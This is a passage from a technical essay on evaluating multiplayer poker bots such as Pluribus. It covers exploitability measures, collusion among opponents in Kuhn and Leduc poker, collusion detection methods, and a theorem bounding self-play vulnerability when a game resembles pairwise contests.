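| Six cards | Fictitious play | Better than CFR; both better than projected exploitability descent |

In the five-card game, CFR did extremely well for several hundred passes and then became significantly worse. The two-player theorem rules out such a lasting decline because its bound on the average strategy's error keeps shrinking. With more players, a longer run may not make the strategy harder to exploit. Developers of a six-player bot could not easily notice such a decline because they cannot compute the deviation gain.

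The best results came from a hybrid that ran fictitious play for 1,000 passes and then switched to projected exploitability descent. It brought the largest gain well below 0.0001. But the new method stores payoffs for combinations of all three players' action sequences, which is already impractical for three-player Leduc poker, so it cannot yet be applied to games near the size of hold'em.

Fictitious play also did better than CFR in Ganzfried's 2020 experiments on randomly generated games, where all players choose one action at the same time. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1. With three actions per player, the average deviation gain after 10,000 passes of CFR was 0.008 for three players, 0.020 for four and 0.035 for five. With five players and five actions each, it was 0.066 for CFR and 0.054 for fictitious play. Both methods tended to end further from equilibrium as games grew. These games have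 no cards or betting, and players' payoffs are unrelated to each other, so the results are weak evidence about poker. Still, they show that good results with three players may not carry over to six.

### What would count as a test of Pluribus

The experiment with five copies of Pluribus roughly tested its deviation gain, with human professionals searching for a better strategy. A player can always break even on average by playing the bot's own strategy, so the deviation gain is at least zero. The professionals lost, so their results do not raise that lower bound. The experiment with five professionals and one copy did not test vulnerability, because the professionals were trying to win chips for themselves, not to make Pluribus lose as much as possible.

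Brown and Sandholm report no test in which a program searched for a best response to Pluribus. Outside researchers cannot run such a test on the original bot because its code is unreleased. Brown and Sandholm explain that poker is played commercially and that "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits". Most of the code also comes from earlier work by Sandholm's laboratory, and two companies hold exclusive licenses to that work. Brown and Sandholm have an ownership interest in both companies.

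The published hands show too little of Pluribus's strategy to replace access to the program. In 10,000 hands, Pluribus would be dealt a pair of aces about 45 times on average, or seven or eight times in each of the six seats. That is too few to estimate how often it raises with aces, let alone how it plays them after particular bets on later rounds.

Computing Pluribus's blueprint cost only about $144, so researchers could build a similar bot from the published pseudocode. If an exploiter won heavily against the copy, that would suggest the method tends to leave large weaknesses. It would not measure how much an opponent could win from Pluribus, because Brown and Sandholm chose the blueprint's bet sizes by hand and a new training run would produce a somewhat different strategy. The two bots might still share some weaknesses, as the attack on KataGo also worked against other Go programs it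 was not trained to beat.

To measure deviation gain, a tester with access to the program would seat one exploiter at a table with five frozen copies of the bot. The copies would have to search during play, as Pluribus did against people, because an exploiter that beats only the blueprint may fail against the full bot. The exploiter would have to be able to bet any legal amount, and the tester would have to measure its winnings in every seat on hands not used in training. Local best response would also require the bot's action probabilities for every hand it could hold. Pluribus computes these during a search, but random sampling makes them vary between searches, so the tester would have to average over several.

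Such a test is feasible on modern hardware. Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself on a machine with two processors. At that speed, 10,000 hands take a little over two days. Training an exploiter could require far more hands, and ten million would take more than six years on one machine, or a little over two days on a thousand. Training the exploiter against the blueprint, which needs no search, and then testing it against the complete bot would take less computation.

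If an exploiter won 500 mbb/game from five copies of the strategy, the deviation gain would be at least 500, but each copy would lose only 100 on average. To learn how much a single copy could lose, a tester would have to replace the other five players with programs trained to reduce its winnings. The definition of vulnerability requires these programs to act without seeing each other's cards.

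## Checking for losses to opponents who cooperate

With more than two players at the table, opponents can hurt a bot together, even without an agreement, as three-player Kuhn poker shows.

### How one player can move winnings between the other two

Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, describe an infinite family of equilibria for the four-card game. They found the family by examining strategies that a sampled version of CFR produced from different random seeds, then proved that every member is an equilibrium.

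Player 1 always checks first in these equilibria, and player 2 then checks or bets. In one part of the family, the other two players can keep the same strategies whichever equilibrium player 2 chooses:

- If player 2 bets, player 3 calls only with an ace. If player 3 folds, player 1 calls with every ace and half of all kings.
- If player 2 checks, player 3 bets every ace and half of all queens. Player 1 then calls only with an ace.

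The table gives the average results in chips per 96 hands while players 1 and 3 keep to these strategies.

| What player 2 bets | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | −2 | +4 | Yes |
| Every ace, a quarter of jacks and queens | −3 | −2 | +5 | Yes |
| Every ace, nothing else | −6 | −2 | +8 | No |
| Every jack and queen, nothing else | +10 | −2 | −8 | No |

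Player 2 loses 2 chips in every row, so changing strategy costs player 2 nothing. With an ace, for example, checking sometimes wins an extra chip from player 3, who bluffs with a queen. Betting wins an extra chip equally often from player 1, who calls with a king. (In the second row, player 2 must also call more often with a king for the profile to be an equilibrium, but this doesn't affect the averages.)

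In general, player 1 loses (1/2 + β)/24 chips a hand, player 2 loses 1/48 and player 3 wins (1 + β)/24. Player 2 can set β anywhere from 0 to 1/4. The two equilibria that Ganzfried's solver and Gambit found for this game fit these formulas, with β equal to 0 and about 0.16.

The last two rows lie outside the family, but they use the same strategies for players 1 and 3. Szafron and colleagues recommend this kind of strategy for player 3 because it guarantees at least 4 chips per 96 hands, provided that the others also play strategies from the family. In the last row, player 3 loses 8 chips per 96 hands. The first row has a deviation gain of zero, yet player 3's vulnerability there is at least 12 chips per 96 hands, or 1/8 of a chip per hand. Player 2 might cause this loss unintentionally, because a player who looks only at their own results has no reason to prefer one row to another. Player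 3 could respond by calling with kings, but a bot with a fixed strategy would keep losing.

If the pot is large enough, the same freedom exists in an even smaller game that Billingham (2017) analyses in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*. Billingham notes that in repeated play, player 2 could use this freedom to reward one opponent or punish the other.

### What a team can achieve

Players who agree to share their winnings can do more. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied a team with a common payoff facing a single adversary. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the members choose their strategies to maximize the team's guaranteed payoff, but each member randomizes independently. For two members against player 3, that guarantee is

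the maximum over σ₁ and σ₂ of [the minimum over σ₃ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂, σ₃) + u₂(σ₁, σ₂, σ₃)].

In the correlated version, the team chooses a probability distribution over pairs of plans. In *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, Farina (2021) compares this to writing several joint plans, sealing them in envelopes and secretly drawing one before each game. The members don't have to meet to draw it, because each can use the time on a shared clock to generate the same random number.

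Farina illustrates the difference with pennies. Two team members and an opponent each secretly choose heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match. If the members choose heads with probabilities x and y, the opponent can hold the team's expected winnings to the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y). The team does best with x = y = 1/2, which guarantees 1/4. If the members instead share one coin flip, they always match each other and match the opponent half the time, which guarantees 1/2. If one member could also see the opponent's penny and tell the other, the team would win every time.

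The gap grows with the size of the team. Five members who must all match the opponent can guarantee only 1/32 if they randomize independently, but still 1/2 with a shared coin. But these are extreme cases, and in the random games tested in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, teams lost very little by being unable to communicate.

A shared coin gives no advantage against a fixed strategy. If the opponent in the penny game always flips a fair coin, the team can win half the time by choosing heads every time. Sharing cards can still help. Two hold'em players who share their cards can reduce the bot's possible hands from 1,225 to 1,128, and five can reduce them to 861. They can also arrange for whoever has the best hand to stay in.

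Teammates can pass some of this information without secret messages. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* that a team can agree beforehand that certain actions signal certain cards, using a code their opponents don't know even though they see the actions.

Farina and colleagues computed strategies for two players colluding against a third in small poker games. In four-card Kuhn poker with the lone player in the second seat, the colluders won about 0.0237 chips a hand when they randomized independently and about 0.0335 when they coordinated in advance. In the equilibrium family, the other two players together win 0.0208 a hand from the player in that seat. The solver for independent teams ran out of time before finding the best strategy, and a shorter run of the algorithm for coordinated teams gave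 0.0259 instead of 0.0335.

Farina and colleagues also calculated how much colluders can guarantee winning in a nine-card version of Leduc poker, however well the lone player responds. The colluders win at least 0.153 antes a hand when the lone player sits first and at least 0.053 when the lone player sits second, and they lose at most 0.041 when the lone player sits third. A lone player who rotates through the seats therefore loses at least 0.055 antes a hand on average, about three times the largest deviation gain MacQueen and Wright found for CFR in a slightly different version of Leduc. No strategy can avoid this loss, so even a perfect bot would have a coalition loss in this game. Nobody knows how large the unavoidable loss is in six-player hold'em.

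### Why testing opponents one at a time isn't enough

Changing one opponent's strategy at a time and adding up the bot's losses can give a misleading estimate of how much it would lose if opponents changed strategies together. In the voting game, the odd one out pays the other two players. Suppose the bot always chooses 0 and the other two normally do the same, so everyone earns 0. If either opponent alone switches to 1, that opponent is the odd one out and the bot gains 1/2. Adding the two results gives a predicted gain of 1 if both switch, but the bot would then be the odd one out and lose 1.

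For two opponents A and B, the bot's total loss is

loss from A alone + loss from B alone + interaction,

and here that is −1/2 − 1/2 + 2 = 1. Separate tests measure only the first two terms. The interaction is always zero in games made up of separate contests between pairs of players, but poker players compete for a single pot. One way to collude, for example, is to raise with any cards whenever a partner raises, which drives other players out. A test with only one of the colluders at the table would never trigger this rule.

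At a six-player table, the bot's five opponents can form 26 different groups of two or more. A tester could cover all these groups by training all five opponents together to make the bot lose, since any of them could still play normally. But that search is much harder, and it would include opponents who throw away their own chips. A more realistic threat is a small team that makes a profit overall.

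### Experiments with colluding programs

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, trained such teams with CFR. They used three-player limit hold'em, shortened to two betting rounds, and changed the colluders' payoffs so that each one maximized

own winnings + 0.9 × partner's winnings.

A weight of 0.9 worked best of those Mazrooei and colleagues tried, giving the colluders an average advantage of 53 mbb/game over an ordinary CFR strategy. The partners colluded only through their betting and could not see each other's cards. Mazrooei and colleagues class seeing a partner's cards as cheating rather than collusion.

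Mazrooei and colleagues then created 14 programs, half using a fine abstraction and half a very coarse one. Each possible group of three played a million hands. The table shows some of the average results in mbb/game.

| Type of program | Fine abstraction | Coarse abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders, when their partner is present | 36.6 and 36.1 | −11.5 and −11.9 |
| Ordinary | 32.1 | −14.8 |
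| Defends only against colluding pairs | 32.4 | −14.7 |
| Always defends against collusion | 20.1 | −16.9 |

The colluders' lead looks small because each played with its partner in only 12 of its 78 line-ups. If the whole lead over the ordinary program came from those line-ups, the two stronger colluders gained about 30 and 26 mbb/game in them. Their combined gain of about 56 mbb/game, all lost by the third player, is close to the 53 measured separately.

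Defending against collusion all the time cost the stronger program 12 mbb/game, because most of its opponents were not colluding. A bot would therefore do better to defend only when it has reason to suspect collusion, which requires a way to detect it.

The detection method uses a reference strategy to estimate how much each action changes every player's expected winnings. It scores each pair of players by adding up the effects they have on their own combined winnings. The two real teams ranked first and second among all 91 pairs, with 100.6 and 38.6 mbb/game. A pair of programs that Mazrooei and colleagues had designed to collude by accident, by always favouring whoever sits on a particular side of them, came third with 37.5. Another score, based on whether players treat each other differently from the third player, put an accidental pair first, so the method can flag suspicious play but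 cannot establish intent.

In a smaller test with 100,000 hands per line-up, both real teams still ranked among the top four pairs. The whole match between Pluribus and five professionals had only 10,000 hands, spread across many line-ups.

*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) instead measures how well one player's actions predict another's, and reports that this also works in poker. Both methods look for collusion in hands already played, but they do not measure how much a team could win from a particular bot.

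### Why the Pluribus matches do not test for collusion

The rules forbade the 13 professionals from colluding, and they had little reason to try, since a player who gave up chips to hurt Pluribus would have lowered their own pay.

The matches between one human and five copies of Pluribus do not show how a single Pluribus would do against a team, because any team would have consisted of copies of the bot. Brown and Sandholm say the copies could not collude intentionally, but their strategies might still have combined to hurt the human, as player 2 can hurt player 3 in Kuhn poker.

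The match against five professionals provides some evidence about accidental harm, because Pluribus's win rate of 47.7 mbb/game already includes any losses caused by the way the professionals' usual habits combined. The match provides little evidence about players with different habits, and none about players who plan together.

A direct test would seat two trainable programs with four frozen copies of the bot and reward each program for the pair's total winnings. Two more copies of the bot in those seats would break even on average, so any profit the pair made would be a lower bound on what a team of two could win. The tester could run this with and without letting the partners see each other's cards, and compare the results with a single exploiter's to see how much of the profit depends on having a partner.

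### Cooperating bots in online poker

In *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*, the journalists Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya (2024) describe a large online poker bot operation called Bot Farm Corporation, a group of mathematically talented students in Siberia whose software beat human players and made substantial profits. A 2020 data leak exposed a bot ring. According to *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?*, by the fraud-prevention company SEON, the leaked data covered 60,000 sessions and 50 poker sites, with $3 million in winnings and another $675,000 in refunded fees. SEON sells tools against such bots, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious.

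These accounts show that one organization can run many bots, but not that the bots cooperated at the same table. Coding Horror's *The Rise of the PokerBots* quotes an interview in which the maker of WinHoldEm, an early commercial bot, called "bot-aided collusion" inevitable, but that is the opinion of someone promoting a bot.

Such an organization could easily have its bots cooperate. An owner who collects all the winnings has no reason to care which bot wins a pot, and can let the bots share their cards without sending anything through the poker site. But an owner may prefer to keep the bots at separate tables, where each faces more outsiders and they are less likely to attract suspicion. Hand records from confirmed teams would help show how often bots cooperate and how much they gain. Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable collection of human hands with known colluders, so they had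 to create their own.

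## Explaining why the strategy still beats strong players

No theorem shows that Pluribus will do well against five unfamiliar opponents, yet it finished ahead of professionals after adjusting for luck. Multiplayer poker may be close enough to a set of two-player games for the two-player guarantees to hold approximately. The opponents may also have helped by folding early, making costly mistakes, playing independently or having too little time to find a weakness. These explanations could all be true, but the evidence for each is incomplete.

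### Games that split into two-player contests

MacQueen and Wright looked for a property of a game that would make self-play safe. They start from polymatrix games, in which every pair of players has its own two-player contest. Each player chooses one strategy, uses it in all of their contests and earns the sum of the results. If the payoffs in each contest always add up to a constant, the game is a constant-sum polymatrix game. Poker is not one, because everybody competes for a single pot, but it might be close to one. Two numbers describe how close:

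- δ (delta) is the largest difference between a player's payoff in the real game and in the pairwise version, over all combinations of strategies.
- γ (gamma) is the most a player could gain in a single contest by changing strategy there, when the players' strategies are at or near an equilibrium of the whole pairwise version.

Suppose n players learn by self-play until they reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, and one of them then uses their marginal strategy against new opponents. The player's vulnerability is at most

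(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

The proof has four steps:

1. Payoffs in the pairwise version differ from the real ones by at most δ. The players' joint play is therefore still close to a coarse correlated equilibrium there, and nobody can gain more than 2δ by committing to one fixed strategy.
2. In the pairwise version, each opponent affects a player's payoff separately, so it doesn't matter whether the opponents' choices are correlated. The step that fails in the general multiplayer proof now works, and the marginal strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium with a deviation gain of at most 2nδ.
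3. By the definition of γ, no opponent can gain more than γ in their contest with the player. Each contest is constant-sum, so no opponent can cost the player more than γ either. The effects of the n − 1 opponents simply add up.
4. Returning to the real game can change the player's payoff by δ before the opponents switch strategies and by another δ afterward.

Offense-Defense shows that a small δ alone does not guarantee a small loss. The game is a sum of pairwise contests, so δ is 0. But in the equilibrium where player 0 relaxes, each attacker could gain 1 if only its contest with player 0 counted, so γ is 1. The bound is therefore 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

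### Removing bad play can make a game fit

A game that doesn't split into pairs may do so once the players stop making obvious mistakes. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game called Bad Card. A dealer, who never wins or loses anything, gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good cards. The player with the bad card can fold, which returns everyone's stake, or call. After a call, each of the other two can call or fold, and those who call take the pot. If both fold, the player with the bad card wins it. With a stake of 1, that player's results after calling are:

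| First opponent | Second opponent | Player with the bad card earns |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Calls | −1 |
| Calls | Folds | −1 |
| Folds | Calls | −1 |
| Folds | Folds | 1 |

When the first opponent folds instead of calling, the result rises by 2 if the second opponent also folds, but doesn't change if the second opponent calls. If the hand were a set of separate two-player contests, the change would be the same in both cases. Any pairwise version therefore gets at least one of the four payoffs wrong by 1/2 or more.

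However, folding a good card is a dominated action, because calling always wins at least a share of the pot. If nobody folds good cards, only the first row remains, and pairwise contests can reproduce the game exactly. CFR tends to eliminate dominated actions, so a pairwise version may fit the strategies it produces much better than it fits the whole game.

MacQueen and Wright therefore prove a second version of their theorem, which measures δ and γ only for strategies that self-play programs would learn. The bound has the same form but covers only opponents who use such strategies. Few actions in Texas hold'em are dominated, so a good fit would require strong players to avoid many other kinds of play as well.

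### The experiment with Leduc poker

To see whether a real poker game behaves like a set of pairwise contests, MacQueen and Wright trained 900 strategy profiles for three-player Leduc with CFR+ and divided them into 30 groups of 30. Within each group, they formed every line-up that takes each player's strategy from any of the 30 runs, for a total of 30³ = 27,000. They then adjusted the payoffs of the pairwise contests to match the real results as closely as possible while leaving players little to gain by changing strategy in any one contest.

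| Measure (antes per hand) | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| γ | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

For three players, the averages imply a bound of

2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026 antes per hand.

The researchers also calculated the largest loss in each group directly. The bounds were 1.89 to 3.05 times these losses, and 2.51 times on average, so a typical loss was about 0.01 antes. Self-play also ends close to equilibrium in this game. CFR+ came within 0.004 in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025), and a newer variant came within about a millionth in *When Are We Near Nash?* (2026).

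The 900 runs differed only in small random starting values, so the vulnerability result covers only opponents who learned in the same way. MacQueen and Wright measured how much two profiles in a group differed in how often they led to each possible course of a hand, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The most different pair in a group typically scored only 0.22. The group with the greatest variety also had the largest loss, which suggests that less familiar opponents could do more damage. The program also measured δ on the same line-ups it had used to fit the contests, so the small δ values don't show that the contests would predict results for new strategies.

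A second experiment shows that the fit is not always close. In a tiny version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, player 1 sees whether the hidden hand is A or B and sends one of two signals. If both partners then choose the matching action, everyone earns 1; otherwise everyone earns 0. The signals had opposite meanings in separate CFR runs, so a player could lose almost the whole point when paired with partners from another run. The fitted δ was 0.5 and γ was about 0, which gives a bound of 1.

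### Whether Texas hold'em has the same structure

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play succeeds in multiplayer Texas hold'em because good players, both professionals and programs, use strategies for which δ and γ are small. They did not measure these values in hold'em because the game is too large for their method. With six players the bound is 5γ + 2δ, so if δ and γ were equal, each would have to be about 7 mbb/game or less to guarantee vulnerability below 50 mbb/game. Results from a three-player game with eight cards are weak evidence of whether hold'em strategies meet that standard.

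Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, show that the fit can be very poor when players may use any strategy. In three-player Kuhn poker, they fix player 3's strategy and give players 1 and 2 two strategies each. Player 3's average winnings in the four combinations are:

| | Player 2 uses a | Player 2 uses b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses a | 2 | −1.0833 |
| Player 1 uses b | −0.6667 | 0.25 |

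In a sum of pairwise contests, player 2's switch from a to b would change player 3's winnings by the same amount in both rows. Here it lowers them by 3.0833 in the first row and raises them by 0.9167 in the second, a difference of 4. However this error is spread over the four payoffs, at least one of them is wrong by at least 1 ante, so δ is at least 1. The bound is then at least 2 antes, which is useless because nobody can lose more than 2 antes in a hand.

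The conjecture concerns only the strategies of good players, so this result doesn't refute it. In one of the combinations, Player 3 wins an average of 2 antes a hand, compared with about 0.04 to 0.05 in the known family of equilibria, so at least one player must be playing terribly. But the example shows that any protection the pairwise structure gives could disappear when opponents play strangely, even if doing so hurts them.

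The Pluribus matches offer a rough check. If hold'em were exactly a sum of pairwise contests, Pluribus would win the same amount from a given professional whoever else sat at the table. One copy facing five professionals would then win as much, on average, as a professional of the same strength would lose to five copies. The single copy won 47.7 mbb/game, and professionals facing five copies lost 32.7. The difference of 15 has a standard error of about 29, so it is consistent with the prediction, but also with a true difference of 70. The two formats also used different people.

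The theorem also doesn't cover search during play, which replaces much of the self-play strategy. Li and Huang measured how often a search makes a three-player strategy profile easier to exploit. One of their methods, like Pluribus, takes all players' earlier actions into account when estimating hidden cards. It raised the deviation gain by more than 0.02 antes in 20% of searches in Kuhn poker, but in only 2% in a six-card version of Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, it did so in 36% of searches, but there were only 11. Search without a guarantee can therefore be harmless most of the time, but these games are too small and their results too varied to show how often it would do harm in hold'em.

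### Most players fold early

Hold'em might be easier than other multiplayer games because most players fold, and once only two remain, the rest of the hand is a two-player contest. Li and Huang found in a related card game that a shared pot prevents the game from being split into pairwise contests only when other players' actions affect how a pair divides the pot. Players who have folded can't act for the rest of the hand.

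*Beyond Reasoning* states that a large percentage of no-limit hold'em hands come down to two players after the first betting round, but gives no figure. The rate of about 70% for the bot IR16 in three-player limit hold'em doesn't apply to six-player no-limit tables, where four players have to fold to leave two. Researchers could calculate the rate for Pluribus from its 10,000 published hands.

Even if a high percentage of hands had only two players at the flop, the bot would not be safe, because its estimates of which cards people kept would still depend on a six-player betting round. Hands with three or more players may also have larger pots. Most importantly, opponents can lower the percentage by folding less. Suppose a bot wins 80 mbb per hand when two players see the flop and loses 100 when more do. If two players see the flop in four fifths of hands, it wins an average of 0.8 × 80 −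 0.2 × 100 = 44 mbb per hand. If its opponents call more often and that share falls to half, it loses 10, even if its results in each kind of hand stay the same.

The early three-player bots provide some evidence for this risk. IR16 lost heavily to Always-Raise and Probe, which never fold, but PR2, from the same algorithm, won at the same table. Opponents that never fold can therefore expose a weakness, but they don't defeat every strategy from multiplayer self-play.

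### People make costly mistakes

A balanced strategy can win chips from opponents' mistakes without identifying who makes them. If an opponent calls too often with weak hands, a player who bets strong hands as usual wins more from that opponent.

With six players, a mistake still costs the player who makes it, but the money may go to any of the other five. Suppose they split it equally. A player whose mistakes cost 100 mbb/game then gives each opponent 20. Against five such players, a bot that makes no mistakes wins 5 × 20 = 100. By the same arithmetic, Pluribus's win rate of 47.7 mbb/game would mean the professionals played about 48 mbb/game worse than Pluribus on average.

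That is plausible, because leading heads-up specialists lost three times as much to Libratus. But heads-up players take part in every hand and have more chances to make mistakes. Six-player hold'em also has no known equilibrium strategy that researchers could use to calculate how much each error loses.

Ganzfried and colleagues provide the most direct multiplayer test, although it involves no people. An equilibrium strategy from one end of a recommended range finished first against ten student programs at three-player Kuhn poker, and one from the other end had the same total score. The choice of equilibrium therefore mattered little against these opponents, perhaps because they made such large mistakes. The two weakest programs lost 9.56 and 3.48.

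The argument that Pluribus wins because its opponents make mistakes is easy to overstate when those opponents are professionals. Darren Elias admired how well Pluribus mixes its actions, but good mixing mainly makes the bot harder to exploit. Its profit has to come from opponents choosing actions that lose chips.

### Opponents act separately and have little time

A strategy that is vulnerable in theory can still do well in practice if the opponents who could hurt it have no reason to do so. They may still hurt the bot by accident, as player 2 can hurt player 3 in Kuhn poker, but the same freedom also allows player 2 to double player 3's winnings. Unless opponents tend to make the harmful choices, these accidents may partly cancel out over many line-ups. This could explain a good average result even if the game has no special structure, but it would not protect the bot from opponents working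 as a team.

A single opponent might also miss a real weakness. An edge of 50 mbb/game takes about 90,000 hands or more to notice from chips alone, and a rare mistake is even harder to spot. Suppose the bot makes an error worth 5 big blinds in a situation that arises once in 1,000 hands. The error costs it only 5 mbb/game, and the situation comes up about ten times in a 10,000-hand match. Even then, opponents may not see the bot's cards, because players who fold don't show them. But if an opponent learns to create the situation once in 20 hands, the same error costs the bot 250 mbb/game.

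If this explanation is right, Pluribus would keep winning until somebody found the right approach, as KataGo did.

### A comparison with liar's poker

In liar's poker, everyone stays involved until the end, so early folds cannot help the bot. *Beyond Reasoning* tests a self-play program called Solly in a three-player version. Each player holds three digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all three hands or challenging the last bid. If both opponents challenge, the bidder can let the bid stand or make one higher bid. The final bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each of them 1 unit if it is wrong.

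Solly's opponents had decades of experience and had played for high stakes on Wall Street. Over 100 hands against two of them at a time, Solly won 0.17 units a hand, with a standard error of 0.15. The p-value is 0.27, so the match doesn't show that Solly was better or worse than the humans. It does suggest that a self-play program can compete with experts when nobody folds, though the game was small and the match was short.

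The researchers then trained an exploiter, with a separate version for each seat, against two frozen copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit a round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. A larger neural network did no better. In the two-player game, an exploiter won 0.12 units a hand, with a standard error of 0.03. Since 0.25 units from two copies is about 0.125 from each, adding a third player who never folds did not clearly make Solly easier to exploit. But both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, and the three-player exploiter faced two copies of Solly rather than one copy and a different opponent.

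The result also supports the idea that people may miss a weakness. An edge of 0.25 units is less than two standard errors over 100 hands, so even a person who had found the exploiter's strategy could not have relied on a 100-hand match to show that it worked. The exploiter trained for a million steps, while the experts estimated that they had played 40,000 to 50,000 hands in their lives.

A preliminary test with language models shows how opponents can affect each other when nobody leaves the hand. Solly won 9 units per 100 hands heads-up against o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. Against two copies of o3, it lost 3 units per 100 rounds, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. The researchers think o3's bids revealed its digits, and that the copy seated just before Solly benefited most because it interpreted the other copy's bids correctly. The copies had no agreement to cooperate.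 The paper doesn't give the number of rounds or a margin of error for this test, so Solly's small loss may be due to chance.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Someone with access to Pluribus, or to a similar bot, could test each explanation by changing the opponents and keeping the bot's strategy fixed.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The game resembles pairwise contests | Change two opponents' strategies separately, then together | The two separate effects add up to the joint effect |
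| Most players fold early | Use opponents who fold less before the flop | The bot does worse as more players see the flop |
| People make costly mistakes | Replace the people with strong, separately trained bots | Most of the profit disappears |
| Opponents act separately | Train two opponents to maximize their joint profit | They win much more than two opponents trained separately |
| The weakness is hard to find | Train one exploiter on millions of hands | It wins far more than the professionals did |

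The first test matters most for the conjecture, and it should include imitations of human players as well as self-play programs. If the effects added up for both groups but not for programs that play strangely, the conjecture would be right, but the bot could still be vulnerable. The exploiter test is the most useful for judging safety. If several well-designed exploiters failed, it would be less likely that the professionals lost because they lacked time.

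The tests need to control for opponents' mistakes. Opponents who fold less also make more mistakes, so the bot could win more from them even while it plays worse in pots with several players. To separate the two effects, a tester could put a stronger bot in the same seat with the same cards and measure how much more it wins.

The published hands can show how often several players saw the flop, but there are too few to show how well Pluribus did in those hands. If several players saw the flop in 2,000 of the 10,000 hands, and those hands varied as much as the rest, the average result in chips would have a standard error of about 200 mbb per hand. Hands with several players probably vary more, which would make the error larger.
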